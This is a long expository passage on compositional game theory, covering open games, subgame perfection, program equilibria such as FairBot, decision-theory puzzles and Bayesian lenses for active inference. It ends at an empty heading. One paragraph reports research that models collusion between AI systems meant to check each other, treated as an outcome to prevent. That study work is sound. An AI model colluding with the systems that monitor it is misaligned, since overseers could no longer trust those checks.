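The 2016 rule tests the incumbent's plan only at the move actually made, so it accepts two equilibria, (in, accommodate) and (out, fight). In (out, fight), the entrant stays out because of a threat that the incumbent would not want to carry out. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) recommends discarding such a solution, since the entrant should realise that fighting would hurt the incumbent once entry had happened. The usual remedy is Reinhard Selten's subgame perfect equilibrium, which *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines as a joint strategy that induces a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, a condition that only (in, accommodate) meets.

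*A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) gives a stricter rule for sequential composition, which requires the second game's strategy τ to be an equilibrium after every move that some strategy of the first game could produce. Fighting is not an equilibrium after "in", so the rule excludes the empty threat to fight.

The stricter rule has a drawback, however, which a guessing game illustrates. A chooser picks left or right and gets 1 for left. A guesser, who can't see the choice, gets 1 for matching it. The obvious equilibrium is for both to pick left. In a string diagram the two players are boxes on separate wires, and sliding the guesser's box to the right of the chooser's should change nothing. But the stricter rule then treats the guesser as part of a second stage and requires one guess to be best against both left and right. No guess is best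 against both, so both picking left no longer counts as an equilibrium. The law that relates "then" to "while" therefore fails, even though Ghani, Kupke and colleagues state the rule as part of a theorem that open games form a symmetric monoidal category. Hedges reports that his earlier attempt to put subgame perfection into the composition rule failed in the same way, and so could not support string diagrams.

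Two other methods remove the threat without changing the 2016 rule. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues also define one of them, a conditioning operator. A modeller applies it to a component that should react to earlier moves, and the new component accepts a strategy only if its response to each possible move is an equilibrium. Applying the operator to the incumbent rules out fighting. The modeller does not apply it to the guesser, who sees no earlier move.

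Hedges instead separates the game from its solution, which he defines as a map into the game from a trivial game. A solution of the incumbent's component must be best after every observation, so the incumbent accommodates, and the values 0 for "out" and 1 for "in" are passed back to the entrant's component. In any solution of that component for those values, the entrant enters. Hedges proves that in finite games where the players move in turn and see all earlier moves, the solutions assembled in this way, one component at a time, are exactly the subgame perfect equilibria. The Nash equilibria are all the solutions of the composite game, including those that do not split into solutions of its components, such as (out, fight).

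### Selection functions and arenas

So far, the players maximise a number, but selection functions allow other goals. A selection function δ : (Y → R) → 𝒫(Y) takes a payoff function and returns a set of acceptable moves. The standard example, argmax, returns the moves with the highest payoff.

Suppose two people each go to place A or place B, and each person's outcome is the place the other one chooses. One selection function, "fix", accepts a move if it equals the outcome. Another, "anti-fix", accepts a move if it differs from the outcome. Two fix players coordinate, with equilibria at (A, A) and (B, B). Two anti-fix players avoid each other. If one player uses fix and the other uses anti-fix, the game is matching pennies, which has no equilibrium unless the players randomise. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues obtain all three games from one diagram by changing only the selection functions.

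They argue that a compositional theory needs this generality because a group of maximisers need not behave as a maximiser. A single agent controlling both sides of the prisoner's dilemma would cooperate, but two separate players don't. However, selection functions alone are not enough for games in sequence. Ghani (2025) points out in *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* that when theorists compose selection functions in sequence, they supply the first game's payoff function from outside. Open games compute it from what comes next, which is the purpose of k′.

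In a later account, Capucci divides a game into an arena and its players. The arena is a parametrised lens whose parameters are the strategies. Each player is a selection function that takes feedback from the arena and picks out acceptable strategies.

The division makes clear who is deciding. In one example, two offices of a firm each choose software A or B. The firm earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. If the firm is one player that controls both parameters, its selection function compares pairs of choices and accepts only (B, B). If the offices are separate players who each want the firm to earn more, (A, A) is also an equilibrium, since an office that switches alone lowers the earnings from 1 to 0. Capucci expresses this difference with a map called the Nashator, which takes the joint payoff function and gives each player the payoffs from changing only that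 player's own choice. The Nashator makes the assignment of feedback to arenas a lax functor, and Capucci interprets the laxness as the difference between two players who compete and two who act together. The 2016 rules always assign composed decisions to separate players, even if the same firm makes both.

### What the variants add

Bayesian open games add chance and private information. Atkey, Kupke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Compositional Game Theory, Compositionally* that Bolt, Hedges and Zahn obtained them by replacing lenses with optics. The context can then contain a record that affects payoffs but that the player cannot see. For example, suppose that with probability p the incumbent prefers fighting, and that the entrant cannot tell whether it does. The entrant's expected payoff from entering is (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p, so it should enter if p is below one half. The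 threat to fight is now credible when it comes from an incumbent that prefers fighting, so subgame perfection does not rule it out.

Iterated open games add endless repetition. In Selten's chain-store game, an incumbent faces a different entrant in each of several towns. Fighting early entrants might seem a credible way to deter later ones, but reasoning backwards from the last town leads every entrant to come in and the incumbent to accommodate each time. An infinite game has no last round to reason back from. Ghani, Kupke and colleagues define the endless repetition of a game G by the equation

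G_ω ≅ (Y → G_ω) ∘ G

Here G_ω denotes the infinite game, and the arrow from Y denotes the conditioning operator. The equation means that playing forever is equivalent to playing one round of G and then playing forever with strategies that can react to that round's move. The construction accepts any function from infinite sequences of moves to payoffs, so the modeller does not have to choose a discount rate in advance. It covers only games that pass payoffs back unchanged.

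Approximate equilibria are useful when payoffs are uncertain or exact equilibria are too hard to compute. Ghani calls a strategy approximately optimal for a payoff function k, with tolerance ε, if it is exactly optimal for some payoff function that differs from k by at most ε everywhere. After entry, for instance, the incumbent's payoff is −1 for fighting and 1 for accommodating. Raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 makes them equal, so fighting is approximately optimal at ε = 1, even though its actual payoff is 2 less than that of accommodating.

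For games in parallel, the approximate equilibria of the whole are exactly those that come from the approximate versions of the parts, as long as one can always tell whether two moves are the same. For games in sequence, Ghani proves only that every approximate equilibrium of the whole passes the approximate tests on the parts, so checking the parts separately won't miss an approximate equilibrium but may accept false ones. Both results assume that the coutility functions do not magnify differences in payoff.

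The Arrow-based construction of 2021 gives a way to define new kinds of open game without proving from scratch that each forms a symmetric monoidal category, as earlier theorists had to. Atkey and colleagues build the definition in three layers, using Arrows, a notion from functional programming for processes that compose. The bottom layer fixes how play and feedback travel, the middle layer attaches an equilibrium condition, and the top layer indexes everything by strategies. Someone who changes a layer has to check only a few local conditions. The method recovers the optics-based, best-response and probabilistic versions, and gives a new version in which the type of payoff can depend on the move. The equilibrium condition can also return a list of reasons instead of just "yes" or "no", which is useful in software.

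### The Open Game Engine

The Open Game Engine is a library in the programming language Haskell. A modeller writes each game as a block of lines that name its inputs, outputs and payoffs, and can reuse the block inside larger games. The modeller then supplies a strategy profile, and the engine lists every player who could do better by deviating, with the player's current payoff, the best move and the payoff for that move. If the list is empty, the profile is an equilibrium.

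*Composing games into complex institutions* (Frey, Hedges and colleagues, 2021) uses the engine to model irrigation in Nepal, where farmers near the head of a canal can leave too little water for those further down. In the simplest version, three farmers share 10 units of water. Each one either opens the gate a crack and takes 2 units, or floods the field and takes 5. The engine lists the farmers who could get more water by changing only their own choice. If all three take 2, it lists all three, since each could get 5 by flooding. If all three flood, the list is empty. It is also empty if the first two flood and the third does not, because no water is left for the third farmer.

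Adding a monitor changes the result. With a pay rate of 0.2 and a punishment rate of 0.7, there is an equilibrium in which the monitor works and all three farmers take 2 units. The last farmer would get 0.5 by flooding, compared with 1.6 by complying.

Frey and colleagues tried several such mechanisms, changing one parameter at a time. No single mechanism stabilised equal sharing, and they could not make it the unique equilibrium without combining several kinds of incentive. They note that this result holds for one season, while real farmers meet again every year. The result also comes from exploring variants, so it is not a theorem about irrigation. They modelled two other institutions, a four-stage market in carbon permits and a process for choosing between labour contracts, but reported no comparable results for them.

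### A representational advance

Frey and colleagues describe compositional game theory as "a representational advance." They offer no new equilibria and no faster way to find existing ones, and they say that the compositional version overcomes no formal limitation of classical game theory.

Building games from smaller pieces helps anyone who models a large system. A standard payoff table for the three farmers has 8 outcomes and 24 payoffs. Adding the monitor as a fourth player doubles the outcomes to 16. Changing the cost of monitoring then means editing 8 of the 16 cells, and changing the punishment means editing 7. In the engine, each change requires editing only one parameter. If the farmers take turns as monitor, no single table of this kind represents the game, but the diagram changes only slightly. A modeller can therefore compare many institutions, and can use the types of the inputs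 and outputs to detect pieces that don't fit together.

Finding the equilibria still takes a lot of computation. The composition rules reduce checking one profile to one test for each decision, but finding all the equilibria may require checking every profile. Twenty farmers with two choices each have 1,048,576 profiles. The number grows much faster when players make observations, because a strategy must specify a response to everything the player might see. If four players choose in turn between two moves and each sees all the earlier moves, they have 2, 4, 16 and 256 strategies, which makes 32,768 profiles for a game with only 16 possible outcomes.

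Composition cannot remove this computational difficulty in general. Any ordinary game can be represented as a single closed open game, so a fast method for all open games would also work for all ordinary games, and known hardness results are an obstacle to such a method. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues hope for faster methods in particular cases, because those results usually concern games presented without internal structure that an algorithm could use.

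*Game Petri Nets* (Zhu, 2026) attaches small games to the places of a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places and determine what can happen next. If only one game is active at a time, each later game can be summarised by its value to the players who enter it. In the market-entry game, the entrant needs to know only that entering has a value of 1. The computation needed to solve the whole system is then the sum of what the local games need, plus extra work wherever the games form a loop, instead of growing like their product. Zhu cites a model of a company network with 39 segments, where decomposition reduced roughly 10²⁵ tree nodes to about 10⁴. This reduction depends on the games being active one at a time, so it does not extend to many agents acting at once.

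Frey and colleagues accept that a large composite game may have dozens or hundreds of equilibria, and composition does not determine which one the players will reach. This may not matter much to a designer comparing irrigation rules, but it matters more to someone who needs to rule out a harmful outcome, because finding one good equilibrium does not exclude a bad one. In Zhu's nets, a guard that blocks a transition can make an outcome unreachable whatever the players do, whereas a change in payoffs can only make the outcome less attractive.

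## Copies and predictors in open games

The composition rules for open games hold the other players' strategies fixed. This is hardest to defend when another player is an exact copy of the player who is choosing, or has already predicted that player's choice. MIRI's researchers have used both cases to test theories of rational choice.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its exact copy play the prisoner's dilemma from separate rooms. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and its twin gets 0. Both know they reason the same way, but neither can influence the other.

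Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a predictor instead of a copy. The predictor is right 99% of the time. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the agent must take either the opaque box or both.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three theories on these problems. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Defecting earns more whatever the twin does, and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the first contains, so a causal agent defects and takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. Cooperating is evidence that the twin cooperates, and an agent who takes one box can expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking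 both, so an evidential agent cooperates and takes one box. Functional decision theory, which the paper proposes, treats the choice as the output of a mathematical function that the twin also computes and the predictor has modelled. It recommends the output with the best results, so a functional agent also cooperates and takes one box.

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about the smoking lesion problem. In this thought experiment, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, but smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes, as a causal agent does, because the lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision.

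### The twins, wired in two ways

Open games can produce either answer to the twin problem. The calculations below use published definitions but do not come from a published source.

The standard model is two decisions in parallel. Ghani and colleagues' rule evaluates the first player's move with a payoff function k₁ that holds the second player's move fixed. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

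Modelling the players as copies by considering only profiles in which they make the same move doesn't change the result. Mutual cooperation still fails the equilibrium test, because the test compares the payoff of 3 with the 5 a player would get by defecting alone, even though exact copies can never make different moves. To change the result, the modeller has to link the two moves within the test itself.

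Reparametrisation can do this, much as it lets two parts of a neural network share a parameter. The forward map copies a single strategy s to both players, as (s, s), but the backward map returns only the first of the two payoffs instead of adding them. The game then has one strategy to choose, with the payoff function

K(cooperate) = 3  and  K(defect) = 1

A player who maximises K cooperates, and so does the copy.

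The closest published examples give two decisions to one player, as with the firm that chose the software for both its offices. *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (Capucci, Ghani and colleagues, 2021) describes another, in which an equilibrium disappears once one player makes two of the three decisions. But copying a strategy is a stronger step. In the twin case, one player who controlled both moves and cared only about the first payoff would defect in one room and cooperate in the other, for a payoff of 5.

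Cooperating can be the better choice even when the copy is imperfect. If the other player makes the same move with probability q, cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the modeller copies the agent's strategy into the predictor and adds a 1% chance of error, the expected payoffs are the $990,000 and $11,000 above. If the predictor is instead a separate player who wants to guess correctly, then under the standard rule the agent takes both boxes and the predictor expects this.

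The formalism can therefore express either answer, but the modeller chooses the wiring, which is what the theories disagree about. A causal theorist draws two strategies because no influence passes between the rooms, while a functional theorist draws one because both rooms compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory has the same gap. Its formula requires a graph of everything that depends on the decision function's output, and they call finding such graphs "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. A string diagram at least lets a reader see which assumption was made, by showing whether one strategy feeds two boxes.

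### Newcomb's problem as a string diagram

Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, drew Newcomb's problem without open games. Each box in their diagram is a random process that may fail. A comparator box takes two values, outputs their shared value if they are equal, and fails otherwise. The predictor and the agent are separate boxes, and a comparator requires the prediction to match the choice.

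*A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) expresses this kind of model as a short program. The program starts with four equally likely combinations of prediction and choice. A line that requires the two to be equal then eliminates the two mismatches, so taking both boxes always goes with an empty opaque box. With Di Lavore and Román's amounts, 1 in the transparent box and 1,000 or nothing in the opaque one, one box yields 1,000 and two boxes yield 1, which favors the evidential answer of taking one box. Without the line that requires equality, and with both predictions still equally likely, one box yields 500 on average and two boxes yield 501, which favors the causal answer of taking both.

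People who apply the same decision theory can still model a problem differently and reach different answers. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares report that an evidential agent who sees a full box takes both, while Di Lavore and Román report that evidential decision theory recommends taking one. They disagree because Yudkowsky and Soares condition on the agent having seen the full box, after which taking the other box adds $1,000, whereas Di Lavore and Román's procedure conditions on the agent's action but not on what the agent saw. Di Lavore and Román leave a systematic comparison of decision theories to later work.

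### Programs that read each other

In open-source game theory, even causal reasoners can have a reason to cooperate. Each player submits a program, which receives the opponent's source code and returns a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can gain by changing only their own program. The definition holds the opponent's program fixed but not the opponent's move, so a player who switches to a program that defects may face defection in return.

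The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if the opponent's code is identical to its own. Two such programs get 3 each, and any other program gets at most 1 against one of them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this equilibrium is fragile, since adding a comment to one copy's code makes both programs defect. Having each program simulate the other does not work either, because the simulations would nest forever.

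Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid both problems with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument has three steps:

1. By the definition of FairBot, if A is provable then B is true, and if B is provable then A is true.
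2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so "A and B" is true.
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove "A and B".

By Löb's theorem, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. The same theorem led a program to take the smaller bill in the five-and-ten problem. The argument for cooperation depends only on what the programs do, so programs written in different languages can also cooperate. As long as arithmetic proves no falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. No opponent can then get more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, so a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

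FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn it a payoff of 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a stronger system, arithmetic plus the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

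No program is best against every opponent, because for any program X there is another that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues call their set-up artificial, since it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and computations that may be intractably long. Mutual defection remains a program equilibrium, because no program can do better than defect against one that always defects.

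### Findings from 2026

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) limits programs to finding proofs of at most k symbols. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The outcome when these two programs play each other was an open problem.

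Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry argument to solve the match between DupocBot and CupodBot for the proof system they specify. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it would first need a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k. Lean, a program that verifies proofs, has checked the result. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the formalisation, which is about 159,000 lines long.

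Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. They prove that if both players can switch to any move without changing what the other observes, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the original game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. In experiments with eight programs, cooperation appeared abruptly as the information improved. At one setting for how cautious the programs were, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. They use cooperation to model collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so in their application cooperation is the outcome to prevent. The single sharp threshold depends on an assumption that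 certain proofs are too long for the programs to find. Without that assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with adjustable numbers. Each player i chooses a parameter θᵢ, and the player's probability of cooperating increases with θᵢ + γθⱼ, where θⱼ is the opponent's parameter. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player's behaviour responds to the opponent's parameter. Each player repeatedly adjusts its own parameter in the direction that raises its own payoff. If both start near even odds, they initially move towards cooperation when γ is above

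γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

Here R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. With the twins' payoffs, γ* = (5 + 1 − 3 − 0) / (3 + 5 − 1 − 0) = 3/7.

The imperfect copies above have the same threshold in another form. When q = 5/7, switching from defecting to cooperating raises the probability that the other player cooperates by 3/7, from 2/7 to 5/7. In both models, the result depends on how much the other player's cooperation changes with one's own. But the imperfect copies share a strategy, while Todorov and colleagues' players choose separately and are linked because each one's behaviour depends on the other's parameter.

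The threshold concerns only the first steps of learning, so a coupling above it does not ensure that cooperation is an equilibrium. In experiments, a neural network learning the coupling did not reliably find a cooperative one when it started from zero.

### What an open game would need in order to read code

Todorov and colleagues call a game closed-source if each player's behaviour depends only on that player's own parameter. Two open games in parallel are closed-source because each play function receives its own player's strategy and observation but not the other player's strategy.

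The simplest way to represent source-reading players is to treat the program as the move. Each player chooses a program, and the payoff function k runs the two programs on each other and looks up the payoffs. The parallel rule then gives exactly the program equilibria, because k₁ compares the payoffs different programs would get against the opponent's actual program. This only requires that every program eventually return a move against every other, which Duclaux and colleagues also assume. The drawback is that all the reading and proving happens inside k, whose internal workings the composition rules do not describe.

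Representing the reading in the diagram requires more changes. In an ordinary decision, every function from observations to moves is a strategy. If the observation is the opponent's strategy, the set of strategies would have to include every function from itself to the moves. This is impossible for a finite set, because n strategies and two moves give 2ⁿ such functions, which is more than n. A diagonal argument rules it out for infinite sets too. The strategies therefore have to be pieces of code, with an evaluator that runs one piece on another, and they can represent only some of the functions.

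The opponent must also see the new code whenever a player considers changing its program. The parallel rule keeps each player's observation fixed while testing a change, so the opponent would keep responding to the old code. A player could then defect against a FairBot that was still reading a cooperative program, and cooperation would break down. Di Lavore and Román note that their diagrams lack higher-order functions (functions that take other functions as inputs) and recursion, both natural tools for programs that reason about one another. They name extensions of monoidal categories that could supply these tools.

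The open game would also need to describe each player by more than the moves it makes in a given context. Barasz and colleagues do this for a class of programs that includes FairBot and PrudentBot, giving each program a formula in the logic of provability that specifies what it must be able to prove about its opponent before it cooperates. The formulas of two programs, together with those of any simpler programs they refer to, determine how the two play against each other. The formula is therefore a compositional description in Spivak's sense, and Barasz and colleagues wrote software that computes the outcomes from these formulas. The program that cooperates only with identical code falls outside the class, because it can treat two programs differently even when they always behave alike.

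That result relies on unlimited proof search. When proofs are limited to k symbols, the outcome can also depend on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that the program will cooperate, which means proving that the program's own k-symbol search fails. Whether such a proof can be short enough is tied to an open question in logic, which is whether a formal system can prove, in about n symbols, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. If it cannot, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

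## Bayesian lenses and active inference

A Bayesian lens carries evidence backward, whereas the lenses described so far carry corrections, values or payoffs. Its forward map is a probabilistic process that turns hidden causes into observations, and its backward map turns an observation into a revised belief about the cause. Toby St Clere Smithe developed Bayesian lenses to describe how brains work and later extended the approach to artificial agents.

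According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, most or all of what a brain does is approximate Bayesian inference. The brain has a generative model of how things in the world produce sensations, and it uses the model in reverse to infer what caused a given sensation. Predictive coding is one theory of how neurons could do this. Smithe's thesis, *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, describes a typical circuit in which one group of neurons represents a prediction of the incoming signal and another represents the error, the difference between the prediction and the signal. Predictions travel towards the senses, and errors travel away from them. When the predictions are good, sending the errors is much more efficient than sending the whole signal.

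Active inference, which comes from the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this account to action. CyberCat Institute's *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent* (2024), a post by Jules Hedges about joint work with Smithe, gives the example of the prediction "my arm will rise", which becomes a command when it reaches the arm's muscles. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the agent as assuming that it has achieved its goals and inferring which actions would most probably have led there. An agent can therefore make its model and observations agree either by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world.

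### Inverting a process in two stages

Suppose a worn bearing often makes a machine overheat, and overheating often turns on a warning light. Let a mean that the bearing is worn, b that the machine overheats, and c that the light is on, with these probabilities:

P(a) = 0.1
P(b | a) = 0.9  and  P(b | not a) = 0.2
P(c | b) = 0.8  and  P(c | not b) = 0.1

An operator who sees the light come on can directly calculate the probability that the bearing is worn. A worn bearing turns on the light with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and a sound one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. The light therefore comes on with probability 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.289, and Bayes' rule gives P(a | c) = 0.073 / 0.289, or about 0.253.

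The operator can also work backward one stage at a time. The first stage predicts overheating with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. With this as the prior for the second stage, P(b | c) = 0.27 × 0.8 / 0.289 = 0.7474. Inverting the first stage gives P(a | b) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 0.3333 and P(a | not b) = 0.01 / 0.73 = 0.0137. Together these give

P(a | c) = 0.7474 × 0.3333 + 0.2526 × 0.0137 ≈ 0.253

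which is the same answer. Smithe (2020), in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically*, proved that this always works. Write f for the first stage, g for the second, π for the prior on the first stage's input, and f†[π] for the Bayesian inverse of f with that prior. Then

(g ∘ f)†[π] = f†[π] ∘ g†[f ∘ π]

This is the composition rule for lenses, with a prior in place of the original input. *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe, 2023) calls it a chain rule for Bayesian updating because it has the same form as the rule behind backpropagation.

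The result depends on using the prior f ∘ π to invert the second stage. If the operator assumes even odds of overheating instead of a probability of 0.27, P(b | c) rises to 0.889 and the final answer to 0.298. An engineer therefore cannot compute a stage's inverse once and reuse it for every prior, just as a player in an open game has no best move without a context.

Hedges conjectured the rule in 2019, and thinks that a few people already knew it. Its practical value is less settled. Braithwaite and colleagues write that a process of this kind underlies probabilistic programming languages, which can run a program backward from its output. In the CyberCat Institute post, Hedges reports having assumed this too, until finding that these languages treat a program as a single block. If so, they don't yet do inference by stages, though software designers have an opportunity to add it.

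Bayes' rule gives no answer after an observation that is impossible under the model, because it would have to divide by zero. Any belief then counts as a correct inverse, so the composition rule holds only if differences on impossible observations are ignored. *Dependent Bayesian Lenses* (2022) and the 2023 paper remove the ambiguity by restricting the backward map to observations that are possible under the prior. But an embedded agent's hypotheses may not include the true world, so it can still receive an observation that it had ruled out, and the restricted lens then gives it no belief.

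The rule also applies only to stages in sequence. Suppose two machines have bearings from the same batch, so that either both are worn (probability 0.1) or neither is, and both warning lights come on. Inverting each machine's process separately gives a 25% chance that its bearing is worn. Inverting them together gives 0.1 × 0.73² / (0.1 × 0.73² + 0.9 × 0.24²), or about 51%, because each light is also evidence about the other machine. Smithe's thesis notes that inverting processes separately fails in this way for any correlated inputs.

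### Variational free energy

Exact inverses are usually too expensive to compute, so an agent needs a way to judge approximate ones. Variational free energy is the standard measure. If q(x) is the agent's belief about the hidden cause x after observing y, the free energy is

F = D(q(x) ‖ p(x)) − E_q[log p(y | x)]
  = D(q(x) ‖ p(x | y)) − log p(y)

Here p(x) is the prior, p(y | x) is the probability of y given the cause x under the generative model, and E_q is the average over the belief q. D is relative entropy, D(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q − log p], which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they match.

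The second line shows what a low free energy means. Its first term measures how far the belief is from the exact answer given by Bayes' rule. Its second term, −log p(y), is the surprise, which is large when the observation is unlikely under the model. The agent can't easily compute either term, because both depend on the total probability of y over all possible causes. The first line gives the same number but can be computed without that total.

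In the machine example, an operator who sees the light and keeps the old belief of 0.1 has a free energy of 1.316, using natural logarithms. Updating the belief to 0.253 lowers the free energy to 1.241. No belief about the bearing can lower it further, because 1.241 is the surprise of seeing the light on. The operator can lower the surprise only by changing the model or the observation. Cooling the machine until the light goes off lowers it to −log 0.711, or 0.341.

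Unplugging the light has the same effect on this number. The model could tell the two actions apart only if it included the plug and a strong expectation about the machine's temperature. In active inference, such expectations serve as preferences. *Compositional Active Inference* (Smithe, 2021) gives the example of a system that can move around and sense the temperature. If its prior is concentrated on an acceptable range, it lowers its free energy by moving to places within that range. The prior has to be strong, because a system with a weak one could lower its free energy by coming to expect the cold.

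As Smithe's thesis points out, free energy is an upper bound on both the error and the surprise, but minimising their sum need not minimise either one. A learner that changes its model can lower free energy by reducing surprise more than it increases the error in its beliefs.

### Statistical games

A statistical game is a Bayesian lens with a loss function, which scores the lens for a given prior and observation. The first definition, in *Compositional Active Inference I* (2021), borrowed contexts from open games. *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) uses a simpler definition. When two games are composed, the total loss is the second game's loss plus the first game's loss averaged over the second game's posterior for the variable between them.

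Some losses compose exactly under this rule and others only laxly. Suppose the operator inverts the first stage exactly but uses a rule of thumb that the machine is overheating with probability 0.5 when the light is on. The correct probability is 0.747. The figures below follow from Smithe's definitions.

| Loss | Second stage | First stage | Sum | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy (error) | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
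| Maximum likelihood (surprise) | 1.241 | 0.812 | 2.053 | 1.241 |
| Free energy | 1.382 | 0.812 | 2.194 | 1.382 |

Relative entropy composes exactly, because the probability of a particular bearing state and temperature, given the light, is the product of the probabilities from the two stages. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. For this to work, the composite must keep the middle variable, the temperature, as it does in what Smithe calls copy-composition. If the operator reports only a belief about the bearing, each probability is a sum over the two temperatures, and the logarithm of that sum doesn't separate into one term for each stage. The error in the belief about the bearing alone is only 0.018.

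The maximum likelihood loss of the whole is only the surprise of the light. The first stage also has its own loss, the surprise of the machine's temperature. Nobody observes the temperature, so this loss, 0.812 on average, has no counterpart in the whole. Free energy is the sum of the other two losses, so it has the same gap. When the variables have finitely many values, the gap is never negative, and the sum of the stages' losses is an upper bound on the loss of the whole. With continuous variables, the negative logarithm of a density can fall below zero, so this bound is not guaranteed.

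### Models built from separately trained parts

Exact composition lets someone who builds a large model out of small ones set an error budget across the stages. If every stage of a chain has a small relative entropy, averaged over the beliefs that the next stage passes back to it, then so does the chain. But measuring relative entropy requires the exact inverse, which would make the approximation unnecessary. Builders therefore usually can't compute this loss, and the loss they can compute has a gap when stages are composed.

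The gap does no harm if each stage minimises only its own free energy. In the example, the second stage then gives overheating the correct probability, 0.747, and the operator gets the right answer for the bearing. But the sum of the two free energies is lowest when the second stage gives overheating a probability of 0.523, which lowers the probability of a worn bearing from 25% to 18%. The sum penalises overheating twice for being uncommon, once through the second stage's prior and again through the first stage's surprise.

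A builder can avoid this by keeping the middle variable when scoring the whole chain. That score needs only the prior and each stage's conditional probabilities, so it remains practical to compute.

Parts that operate side by side have a separate gap. Smithe (2023) gives a formula for this gap under each of these losses and interprets it as the parts' failure to account for correlations visible to the whole. In the example of the two bearings, further training on one machine at a time would never reveal that the bearings came from the same batch.

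### Passive and active inference

The CyberCat post considers learning in passive inference, where the forward maps are fixed and the system learns only to invert them. Hedges and Smithe split this into a training problem for each stage. The second stage learns its inverse using the first stage's prediction as its prior. The first stage learns from the beliefs that the second stage sends back, much as a player in an open game receives payoffs through the games that follow. If the second stage finishes training before the first begins, the result converges to the correct inverse, which can be shown by working backward from the last stage. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that it also converges if both train at once. If so, engineers could train the stages in parallel.

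Active inference has several meanings. The post's main claim concerns a system that learns its predictions and its inverses together. For such a system, Hedges and Smithe conjecture that the composite can fail to reach true beliefs even if the environment never changes.

The machine example shows a possible source of trouble. Suppose the first stage is still learning and puts the chance that a worn bearing causes overheating at 0.5 instead of 0.9. The prior for the second stage falls from 0.27 to 0.23, and the probability it gives to overheating when the light is on falls from 0.747 to 0.705. The first stage never observes the temperature, so it has to learn from the second stage's 0.705, which its own error has already distorted.

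Hedges calls this emergent, because the composite does not behave like the sum of its parts, and hopes that such effects might explain intelligence and creativity. He offers no evidence for that hope and says that nothing is yet known about how these learning dynamics behave. A failure to reach true beliefs would not be enough to show emergence. An operator who sees only the light could explain its frequency with many combinations of temperature and sensor reliability, and a learner trained as a single block would face the same ambiguity. A test would have to compare the two kinds of learner on the same data. Hedges planned to start with small prototypes of passive inference, but in December 2025 the CyberCat Institute blog still listed no other post under active inference.

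### An explicit interface for each agent

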